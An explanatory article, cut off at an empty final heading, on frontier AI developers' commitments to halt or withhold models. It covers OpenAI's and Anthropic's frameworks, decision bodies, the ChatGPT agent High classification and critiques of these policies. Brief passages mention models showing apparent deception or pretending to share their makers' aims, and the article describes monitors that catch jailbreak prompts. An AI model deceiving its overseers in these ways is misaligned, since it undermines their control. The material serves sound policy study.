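# Commitments to halt or withhold AI models: decision bodies, capability reports and how well the promises have been kept

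## How a safety policy turns test results into a decision to release or withhold

A frontier safety policy sets out how an AI developer will test its frontier models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. Frontier models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. Most policies cover a short list of dangers: help in making biological or chemical weapons, automated attacks on computer systems, and AI that carries out AI research at the level of a human expert. For each danger, the developer usually describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model requires specified safeguards. Many developers also make a withholding commitment, a promise not to train a model that reaches the threshold any further, use it inside the company or release it until those safeguards are in place.

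Such promises are also called if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to prepare them.

### The first policies and the Seoul commitments

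Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, with advice from ARC Evals, the testing group since renamed METR. Anthropic (2023) based it on "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological material. The company placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, meaning it gave early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, by which Anthropic meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could replicate itself. If Anthropic became able to build such models before it could protect them, it would pause building them or delay their release.

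OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which graded risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Every model received two scores per category, one without safeguards and one with them. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored Medium or below with safeguards, and would continue developing only those that scored High or below.

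Governments took up the idea the following spring. On 21 May 2024 the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which include Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which it would regard a risk as intolerable. The strongest commitment is in the fourth paragraph of the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), where the signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply mitigations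 that keep the risks below the thresholds.

The promise is plain, but the commitments are voluntary and the companies choose the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided that they explained the change in public. They only partly kept even the easiest commitment, which was to publish their policies. In December 2025, about ten months after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with published policies. Ten of those had signed in Seoul on the first day. The other six original signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) were not on the list.

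### From a test score to a decision

Developers name the stages differently, and some combine two of them, but the order is much the same everywhere, starting with dangerous-capability tests. For a biological threshold, the ideal experiment, as Karnofsky describes it, would take determined people without expertise, give some of them the model and a basic laboratory, and test whether they could make a weapon more often than the people without the model. No one can run that experiment safely, so developers use substitutes, sometimes laboratory tasks with harmless stand-ins but more often written questions in biology and chemistry. The written tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them would probably fail the real task too, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Even a failure is weak evidence of safety unless the testers have tried hard to get the model's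 best performance.

A model can also cross a threshold between two tests. In 2023 Anthropic addressed this with a buffer measured in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in methods. It promised to test after every fourfold increase, and it aimed to design the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the level it considered dangerous. A model that fell just short of the warning level at one test would be at most about two-thirds of the way to the dangerous level by the next, which would then give the warning. The calculation holds as long as the testers know where the dangerous level lies, but Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do.

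Staff then write a capability report, an internal document in which they use the evidence to argue whether the model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's first version was a monthly report from its Preparedness team, and Anthropic later set out a detailed procedure for its capability reports. Staff may conclude that the model has reached the threshold, that it has not, or that they cannot tell. Uncertainty is common because, as Karnofsky warns, it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability altogether. In that case, some developers apply the threshold's safeguards anyway, which is called precautionary activation.

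If staff conclude in the capability report that the model has reached the threshold, or come close enough, they write a safeguards report arguing that the protections in place are enough for that threshold. Both reports go to a decision body, the named person, committee or board that advises on, takes or reviews the decision to proceed. The outcome can be release, a halt or something between the two. OpenAI noted in 2023 that limiting a model to trusted users might count as an effective mitigation, so a model too dangerous for general release could still go to selected customers without breaching the framework.

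OpenAI illustrated the whole sequence with an imaginary case. The Preparedness team reports that a newly trained model scores High in persuasion. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group, a body of staff from across the company, accepts the evidence, and deployment stops. The team proposes safeguards, the advisers agree, the company's leadership approves the plan and the board does not overrule it. New tests rate the model Medium with its safeguards on, an outside auditor confirms the result, and OpenAI releases the model. Everyone also agrees and the safeguards work in a second scenario, in which staff forecast a Critical score in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI gave no example in which the leadership rejects the advisers' finding, or in which the safeguards fail while customers are waiting.

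### What a safety case adds to a list of test results

Some developers and researchers would like the final document to be a safety case, a stricter form borrowed from nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an argument, set out in explicit steps and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way and setting. Its four components are an objective the system must meet, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold.

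Test results supply only the evidence for a release decision. They could show that a model scored below trained biologists on a written exam, that outside testers failed to extract a weapon design from it, and that a filter catches most dangerous requests, and a reader still would not know whether to release it. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. The developer must say how much risk it regards as acceptable, why a low exam score means that the model could not help a novice, and how long the conclusion will hold.

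Buhl and colleagues sketch an example of a safety case. They set the threshold for unacceptable risk at a yearly probability of one in ten million that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The developer argues that the model is too weak to do such harm and supports the claim with tests for each dangerous capability. The argument allows for a year of expected progress in prompting and in the software around the model. Once that allowance runs out, the developer must prepare a new case. The sketch is only an illustration, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be sound even for models of the near future.

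A developer therefore cannot complete a safety case just by showing that it followed its own policy. It must also explain why a model below the policy's thresholds is safe enough to release. This is more than most of the documents in the later cases provide.

Some engineers in industries that already use safety cases say they give a false sense of assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and nearly as hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Their value depends much on who reviews them. Usually the developer writes the case and an independent party reviews it before it goes to the decision-makers. If the developer's own staff write the case, review it and make the decision, the main protection left is that flaws are easier to find in an explicit argument than in a set of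 test results.

### What a developer can withhold, and who can withhold it

A developer can withhold public release, internal deployment (use by its own staff and systems) or further training, and each measure guards against different risks. Withholding public release keeps a model away from malicious customers, but it doesn't stop a thief from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or prevent the model from doing damage while the company's own engineers are using it. Under the policy that METR quotes, G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, restricts deployment if protections against misuse are missing and pauses further development of the model's capabilities if security is missing.

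Safety policies have defined "deployment" differently. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that its deployment measures applied to a model's outputs "externally or internally", while OpenAI defined deployment as release "for external impact". As written, OpenAI's ban on deploying a model rated High therefore left its own staff free to use one. Only its ban on development, which applied at the higher Critical rating, could restrict what the company did internally.

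METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. These counts predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. They also make the commitments look somewhat stronger than they are, because the wording varies so much. Microsoft said it would pause development and deployment if it could not sufficiently mitigate a risk. Google DeepMind's wording was much looser, giving examples of circumstances in which it would consider a risk acceptable.

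A safety committee may have the power to stop a release, or only to give an opinion. OpenAI divides these roles among several bodies. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee, which OpenAI (2025) dates to May 2024, oversees the decisions. The first framework was more explicit that the leadership could decide without the advisers, who had no power to "filibuster". The board could reverse a decision, but only if it chose to step in.

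### Five questions for each case

Whether a commitment binds anyone depends on details of this kind, and five questions bring them out.

1. Trigger: what event or finding brings the commitment into force?
2. Document: what must someone write before the decision, and who must read it?
3. Decider: who has the final word, as opposed to a right to advise or review?
4. Default: if nobody decides, does the model stay where it is or go ahead?
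5. Exit: how can the developer get out of the commitment?

An exit may be an exit clause, wording in the policy that lets the developer relax its promise in stated circumstances, or simply the power to publish a new version. The two policies of 2023 give these answers:

| Question | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A test result at a warning level set below ASL-3 | A score, with safeguards on, of High (for deployment) or Critical (for development) |
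| Document | Test results, which go to the board and to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The Preparedness team's report, then a case from the chair of the advisory group |
| Decider | A Responsible Scaling Officer sees that staff carry out the policy; the board approves changes to it | The chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse the decision |
| Default | Training stops while staff analyse the result, unless containment measures are ready | The model stays unreleased until its score falls to Medium |
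| Exit | A new version with board approval; looser rules in an extreme emergency, after consultation with governments | A new version, by the same route as any other decision |

Safety policies differ in what happens by default, before anyone has judged a test result. Under Anthropic's 2023 rule, a test result alone was enough to stop training, before anyone had judged how serious it was. OpenAI's rule stopped a release once a model had a score of High, but in OpenAI's own scenario the leadership has to agree to that score first. If the leadership never agrees, the rule does not stop the release.

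Developers withhold models for many reasons, including cost, unfinished products and bad publicity. So a decision to withhold counts as a kept commitment only if the policy in force at the time required it.

### The case for promising early, and why the promise is hard to keep

Karnofsky argues for if-then commitments largely on practical grounds. People who expect dangerous AI within a year or two and people who never expect it can sign the same promise, because the second group believes it will require little of them beyond some testing. The promise gives testers a definite question to answer and gives the company a timetable. If a dangerous capability may arrive in two years, the security team knows when it has to be ready. Regulators can also watch what works before they write it into law.

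A promise to withhold a model costs little while its condition looks remote, but becomes expensive to keep once the condition is met. In a hypothetical case, a developer promises to hold back any model that reaches a certain threshold until its safeguards are ready. It has no such model yet, so the promise costs nothing that year and earns some goodwill. Two years later a model reaches the threshold, and the safeguards need six more months. The model would earn $200 million a month, so keeping the promise now costs $1.2 billion. If breaking it would cost $300 million in lost customers and departing staff, the developer is $900 million better off breaking it. This can happen even if the developer made the promise sincerely. Economists call the problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best when it was made is no longer best when it has to be carried out.

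On the same figures, there are two ways to give the company reason to wait. The first is to prepare early. If that cuts the delay from six months to one, keeping the promise costs $200 million, which is less than breaking it would cost. Anthropic had a similar idea in 2023, when it undertook to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. The second is to make breaking the promise more expensive, which someone outside the company would have to do.

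A threshold that sounds decisive in advance can look debatable as models approach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment a careful person might have written in 2020, to pause if an AI system shows what looks like deception or pretends to share its makers' aims. The post argues that models have since done these things or come close, so companies should pause. No company made that commitment in 2020, so none has broken it. But the thought experiment shows how easily people can come to treat a warning sign as an ordinary research finding by the time it appears. In the discussion of another LessWrong post, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, an objector asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to stop there.

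The more basic objection is that a promise does not bind a company that can rewrite it. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the company's policy as a set of protocols that it was "unilaterally adopting", so the company can also drop them on its own. Requiring board approval slows this down, but the board belongs to the same company. Karnofsky does not really dispute the objection. He writes that voluntary commitments should not be expected to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wants outside auditors and eventually regulation. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning AI researcher, made a similar point when he welcomed the Seoul commitments.

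Karnofsky recommends that early voluntary promises include an exception under which a developer could stop complying if a rival that ignores the rules is close to building a more capable model. Otherwise, he argues, careful companies fall behind and careless ones take the lead. But the developer itself judges how close the rival is, when it has the most to gain from concluding that the rival is close. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter. It allowed the company to loosen restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development threatening imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic also wrote that dangerous models at other companies would not make its own acceptable.

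Still, a safety policy binds a company to some extent. Anthropic promised to publish any change to its policy before it takes effect, and the Seoul signatories promised to give their reasons. A company that wants to escape such a promise has to do so in public, where staff, customers and legislators can compare the old text with the new. Breaking the promise therefore has some cost, though perhaps only the $300 million in the example and not the $1.2 billion. California's Senate Bill 53 goes further. The provisions that METR reproduces require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, although each developer still writes its own.

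## OpenAI's decision bodies, from GPT-4 to ChatGPT agent

By 2022, before OpenAI had a written safety policy, it had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its biggest investor, to review AI systems and approve their release. Little about the board's work is public, and most of what outsiders know is about times when someone reportedly went ahead without it.

### Approvals for GPT-4

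In 2022, before GPT-4 went on sale, Microsoft reportedly tested it on Indian users of its Bing search engine, who did not know what they were using. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* takes this from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. They report that OpenAI advised against the test and that Microsoft proceeded without clearance from the two companies' joint board. In June 2024, Microsoft told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. After the Times article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that the tests had included an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them first. The board could not stop either company from running a test without submitting it for review.

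Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University who sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 to 2023, describes a different failure. In the winter of 2022 Sam Altman, the chief executive, told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives this account, summarising reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. In Farrow's version, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the most controversial features had not been approved.

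The two versions describe the same episode and probably come from the same witness, so they support each other less than they seem to. In an interview that Fortune (2024) covered, Toner had also accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. According to Windows Central, Altman did not tell the directors about the Indian test either, and OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations.

If Toner is right, the directors relied on the chief executive to tell them what the safety board had approved, until one of them asked to see the documents. They also found it hard to act against him. When they dismissed Altman in November 2023, staff threatened to leave en masse, and he returned under a new board. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

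### The scorecard of December 2023

OpenAI published the beta version of its *Preparedness Framework* the following month. The main document under the framework was a scorecard of each model's grades. To find a model's grade without safeguards, staff would test versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question. They would repeat the tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. OpenAI included a sample scorecard with placeholders for the results. In one of its biology tests, specialists with doctorates write instructions for developing a dangerous agent, using either a search engine alone or a search engine and GPT. The model stays at Low if GPT makes no difference to their success.

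A model reached Medium if it gave experts meaningful extra help in making a known chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological threat. It reached High if it enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate course, to make one, or enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. OpenAI called its estimates of these levels "speculative".

The framework improved the directors' access to information. Under the beta text, a director in Toner's position would receive documentation "without needing to proactively ask". OpenAI's announcement, quoted in thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, promised to send the advisers' reports to the leadership and the board at the same time. Independent auditors would also check the scorecard, at intervals that the Safety Advisory Group or the leadership could set.

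The advisers were less independent. OpenAI's leadership appointed the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair after consulting the board, and the chair made any final decision the group needed. The group was to recommend measures that disrupted the company's work as little as safety allowed, with a pause as the "last resort".

### GPT-4o and the board's new committee

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, is the earliest model on OpenAI's list of releases with published Preparedness findings. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the framework's tests into one week to meet a launch date company leaders had already set. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

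OpenAI describes much longer testing in its entry in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, where it writes that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before deployment. Both accounts can be true, because outside testers look for many kinds of misbehaviour in early versions, whereas the framework's tests grade a model on catastrophic risks and are most informative when staff run them on something close to the final version. The framework set no minimum time for these tests, so a one-week schedule did not breach it, but that schedule would have left the advisers little time to ask for more evidence before the launch date.

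The same month, OpenAI announced that its board had formed a Safety and Security Committee led by four directors, including Altman. At first, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. In September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight body led by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). The other members were Paul Nakasone, a retired general; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and D'Angelo. Altman was no longer a member (Morris, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, 2024).

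Together with the full board, the committee also has "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed", a power the Safety Advisory Group has never had. Its members are independent of management, but they are still OpenAI directors. They also depend on the company's leaders to brief them on the safety evaluations for each major release, although OpenAI promised them regular contact with its safety and security teams. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) describes it as a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit with "a sole duty to the mission", and writes that it "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including a right to halt releases.

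### The April 2025 framework, verb by verb

Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, replaced the scorecard with a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. The Safeguards Report lists the ways in which the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. OpenAI notes that it adopted the pair in parallel with Anthropic. The wording at each step shows who has a duty and who has only a power:

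| Step | Who acts | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests before deployment | Staff | "every covered model undergoes" them |
| Finding on the threshold | Safety Advisory Group | "reviews the Capabilities Report and decides on next steps" |
| Protection of a High model | The company | "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk" |
| Advice on release | Safety Advisory Group | can "recommend deployment", "request further evaluation" or recommend other conditions |
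| Final decision | The chief executive or a delegate | "can approve or reject" the advice |
| Review | Safety and Security Committee | "can review decisions" |
| Reversal | Board | "may reverse a decision" |

The strongest wording is that safeguards for a High model "must" be in place before deployment. The wording about the people who are supposed to check the decision is weaker, using "can" and "may".

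The rule on safeguards also depends on two judgements: whether the model has reached High, and whether the safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk. OpenAI puts no number on "sufficiently". The 2023 standard looked more definite, because a safeguarded model had to score Medium or below when staff reran the tests. Version 2 describes that approach as flawed, with some reason. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, even if an attacker with the right prompt could still extract the knowledge. Testing each safeguard separately gives the advisers better information about the real risk, but it means that no score now blocks a release, and the decision depends on what the advisers and the leadership consider sufficient.

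If the advisers find the safeguards too weak, they can recommend stronger ones or a more restricted release. As in 2023, they are to keep their recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The leadership makes the final decision, including "accepting any residual risks", and can still do so without the advisers.

OpenAI loosened several outside checks at the same time. The 2023 text provided for independent audits of the scorecard, while version 2 provides for outside testing of a model's capabilities if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it and the testing is "available and feasible". The leadership no longer has to consult the board before appointing the advisers. The directors no longer receive documents automatically, though the board's committee "will be given visibility into processes" and can demand reports. In September 2024, OpenAI promised the committee briefings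 that partly fill this gap, but that promise is not part of the framework.

The new text is stricter about what happens inside the company. It covers major agents that only OpenAI staff will use, if they substantially advance the frontier. A model with High capability needs stronger security controls even during development. A model with High capability in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", a requirement that first applied to GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

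However, OpenAI now tracks fewer risks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological threats into a research category. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because a company that compared each model with the latest chatbots might never find a large difference. But a model no longer reaches High by enabling an expert to develop a new threat, and it reaches Critical that way only if the threat is highly dangerous.

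### When a competitor goes first

Under the framework, if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

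The clause is narrower than the exception Karnofsky recommends for early promises, which would let a developer stop complying altogether. It also limits a race to the bottom, because OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Suppose safeguards could be graded from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8 and a rival releases a dangerous model at 3. The clause would let OpenAI go down to 4. If the rival had adopted the same clause, it could not then use it to go below 3, because it would have to stay above OpenAI.

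A single reckless developer can still lower the standard for everyone else, because the weaker its safeguards are, the more easily OpenAI can argue that relaxing its own adds little to the danger. Real safeguards also can't be ranked on a single scale, and OpenAI itself decides how its own compare.

When the advisers decide in an ordinary assessment whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they also take into account the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. OpenAI could therefore accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without invoking the exit clause.

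### ChatGPT agent, the first High decision

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on a user's behalf, on 17 July 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI still treated the launch as High in biology and chemistry, a first for any of its models, as Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* notes. It reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that a series of small improvements could carry a model across it even if none of them looked decisive.

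The evidence was mixed. On 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the human average of 40 per cent. It scored higher than any other model on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but below the 42 per cent median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On questions about the unwritten know-how of laboratory work, every model scored above the 80th percentile of experts (63 per cent), but none reached the 80 per cent that the experts achieved by consensus.

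In tests for OpenAI by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. The gap would have been smaller on a fair sample, because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong and that depended on searching the literature, the agent's main strength. Other results may understate the agent's ability, because during some of SecureBio's tests it began answering after a single short step of reasoning instead of working through a long task, and its scores fell below o3's.

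Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that would not refuse dangerous requests. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the model's errors could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. Because the High threshold concerns novices, this evidence suggests that the model was close to it, and a reasonable panel could have placed the model on either side.

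Because it had put the agent in the High class, OpenAI needed safeguards that met the standard. It identified two routes to a biological attack, one in which the model helps a novice and one in which it helps an expert, and sorted biological information by how much it would help an attacker. It trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions for work that could be used for either medicine or an attack. It added two automatic monitors, one that picks out conversations about biology and another that checks those conversations and blocks dangerous answers. Staff and automated systems also look for suspicious accounts and ban them.

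In published tests, the model responded safely to 88 per cent of prompts that specialists had written to defeat its training, compared with 78 per cent for o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI did not class as High. The biology filter caught 96 per cent of biological content in a sample that resembled ordinary traffic, and the second monitor caught 84 per cent of the dangerous content in a set of hard cases. If the layers failed independently, roughly 2 to 3 per cent of the hostile prompts would get through. The true figure could be higher, because a prompt that gets past the model's training may also get past the monitor, or lower, because the tests used deliberately difficult material. OpenAI expected a real attacker to need the model's help for weeks or months, which gives staff time to find and ban the account.

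The sign-off OpenAI describes came from its Safety Advisory Group, which recommended treating the release as High and then found, based on the internal Safeguards Report, that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. The chief executive or a delegate still had the authority to decide on the release. OpenAI published the test results and a summary of the Safeguards Report, leaving out details that might help attackers, so readers can see much of the evidence but not the full report the group relied on.

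Outside reactions differed. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers because OpenAI had acted without waiting for definite proof. The framework requires High-standard security controls for a model with High biological capability, and the online post *ChatGPT Agent* criticized OpenAI for not stating whether it claimed to have them. OpenAI did mention additional controls against theft of the version without refusals, but the post argued that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

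The post also objected that OpenAI had published nothing on misalignment, the risk that the model itself pursues harmful aims. The framework mentions a "misalignment" safeguards report for models with High capability in any category, but the mention appears in a table of potential responses to the ability to act autonomously for long periods. OpenAI could read the passage as applying only to models with that ability, while a critic could read it as applying to every High model, including this one.

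The decision counts as a kept commitment on misuse. The policy in force required safeguards before the release of a High model, and OpenAI put them in place and published evidence for them. OpenAI also went further than the policy required by classing the model as High when it was unsure whether the model met the threshold. For a model that seemed likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI had promised only to start work on safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI kept its commitment on security.

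The commitment did not require OpenAI to hold the agent back, because the safeguards were ready at launch after more than a year of preparation. The following month OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, the same precautionary classification. Neither case shows what the leadership would do if a product were finished and customers were waiting, but the advisers considered the safeguards too weak.

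### Whether the framework guarantees anything

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) conclude that OpenAI's text would not bind the leadership even then. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* analyses the text with affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible for the people who use it. The researchers sort the provisions by strength. A provision may only allow an action, encourage or discourage it, request it, or, at the strongest, demand or refuse it so that nobody can work around it. They then apply this scale to the leadership, the advisers and the board's committee.

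The paper finds that the framework requests, but does not require, tests for a small minority of AI risks. It also finds that the framework encourages the release of models with Medium capability for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous models, especially if competitors do so.

Coggins and colleagues compare the framework with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk and find that it prioritises testing in only three. The count is accurate, but OpenAI didn't intend the framework to cover every risk. It limits the framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and deals with matters such as bias and privacy elsewhere. The count also doesn't show how firmly the framework binds the company on the three categories it prioritises.

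The company would break its own framework if it released a covered model without running the automated tests. Coggins and colleagues nevertheless claim that the framework requires nothing, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard a statute would require nothing either, since people can break it. Coggins and colleagues also read the sentence that lets the leadership decide without the advisers as permission to skip the tests, but that sentence only makes the advisers' participation optional.

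The finding about Medium capability goes further than the text supports in the other direction. OpenAI wrote that it dropped the Low and Medium labels because those levels had played no operational part in its work. With those labels gone, a model below High needs no additional safeguards under the framework. In the researchers' terms, this allows a release, but it is hard to see how it encourages one. Their underlying worry is still reasonable. Under the 2023 definitions, Medium covered models that helped experts make known weapons, and OpenAI released o1, an earlier reasoning model, with a Medium grade in biology and chemistry.

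Coggins and colleagues also write that Altman, the chief executive, co-leads the board's Safety and Security Committee. They cite the notice of May 2024, but he had left the committee by the time version 2 appeared. This correction weakens their case that the committee lacks independence, but doesn't affect their better point that the committee may intervene but isn't required to.

Their strongest argument is about the chief executive's power, although they put it too simply. The text does not permit the chief executive to release a High model without adequate safeguards, since such a model "must" have them. But the chief executive can reject the advisers' finding that the model is High or that the safeguards are too weak, and can accept whatever risk remains. For example, the advisers might find that a monitor misses too many dangerous requests and recommend releasing the model only to vetted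 customers. The chief executive could consider the monitor good enough and release the model to everyone. An outsider would call that a release without adequate safeguards, but the company could reply that the person authorized to decide had found them adequate.

The framework's requirements are mostly procedural. OpenAI must run its automated tests on every covered model, give the results to the advisers and record the advisers' reasoning. For each major deployment, it must publish the scope of its tests and its reasons for going ahead, and for a model beyond the High threshold it must also describe the safeguards, though it may redact or summarise. It must investigate reports that it has broken the policy. It must also have safeguards in place before releasing a High model, but it may choose which ones, because the measures the framework lists are only examples.

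These duties do guarantee some practices, so the paper's title goes too far. A missing test, report or public account would be a clear breach, and an outsider might be able to prove it. Inadequate safeguards would be much harder to prove, because under the framework the people who want to release the model decide whether its safeguards are adequate.

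## Anthropic's capability report procedure and the release of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's leaders also decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but the company handled uncertainty differently. Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from October 2024, staff had to show that a new model was still well short of a dangerous capability. If they could not, Anthropic had to protect the model as though it had that capability.

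Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the first version's promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company had measures in place to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic revised the policy on 31 March and 14 May 2025 and used it until February 2026, when it replaced the policy with version 3 and withdrew its commitment to pause.

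### Safety levels and capability thresholds

In 2023 the label "ASL-3" could refer either to a model or to the protections it needed, but from version 2 of the policy on, it referred only to protections. Every Anthropic model had to meet the ASL-2 Standard, which aimed to stop opportunistic attackers. The ASL-3 Standard consisted of a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model's weights.

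A list of capability thresholds determined which of these a model needed. The list of October 2024 had one entry for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and one for automated AI research. By the release of Claude Opus 4, the list in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had four:

| Threshold | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a CBRN weapon and use it | ASL-3 deployment and security |
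| CBRN-4 | Bring a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state weapons programme | Probably ASL-4 deployment and security, which Anthropic had yet to describe |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the company has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level |
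| AI R&D-5 | Speed up AI progress so much that the effective compute of the best model grows about 1,000-fold in a year | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar written case |

Anthropic derives the figure of 1,000 from its rough estimate that effective compute grew 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The estimate multiplies the yearly gains from more computing power (4.2), more efficient algorithms (2.8) and improvements made after the main training run (3). Two years of such growth in a single year would be 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounds down to 1,000. For CBRN-3, Anthropic compares the model with what someone with funding and up to a year, but no specialist training, could do using the online resources of 2023. The fixed date serves the same purpose as OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

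Anthropic also removed a threshold. In the 2023 policy, early signs that a model could replicate itself would have been enough to require ASL-3. Version 2 made a related ability, doing a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it no longer thought models at that level needed ASL-3 safeguards. The policy set no threshold for automated cyberattacks, but Anthropic promised to keep assessing them.

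### What goes into a capability report

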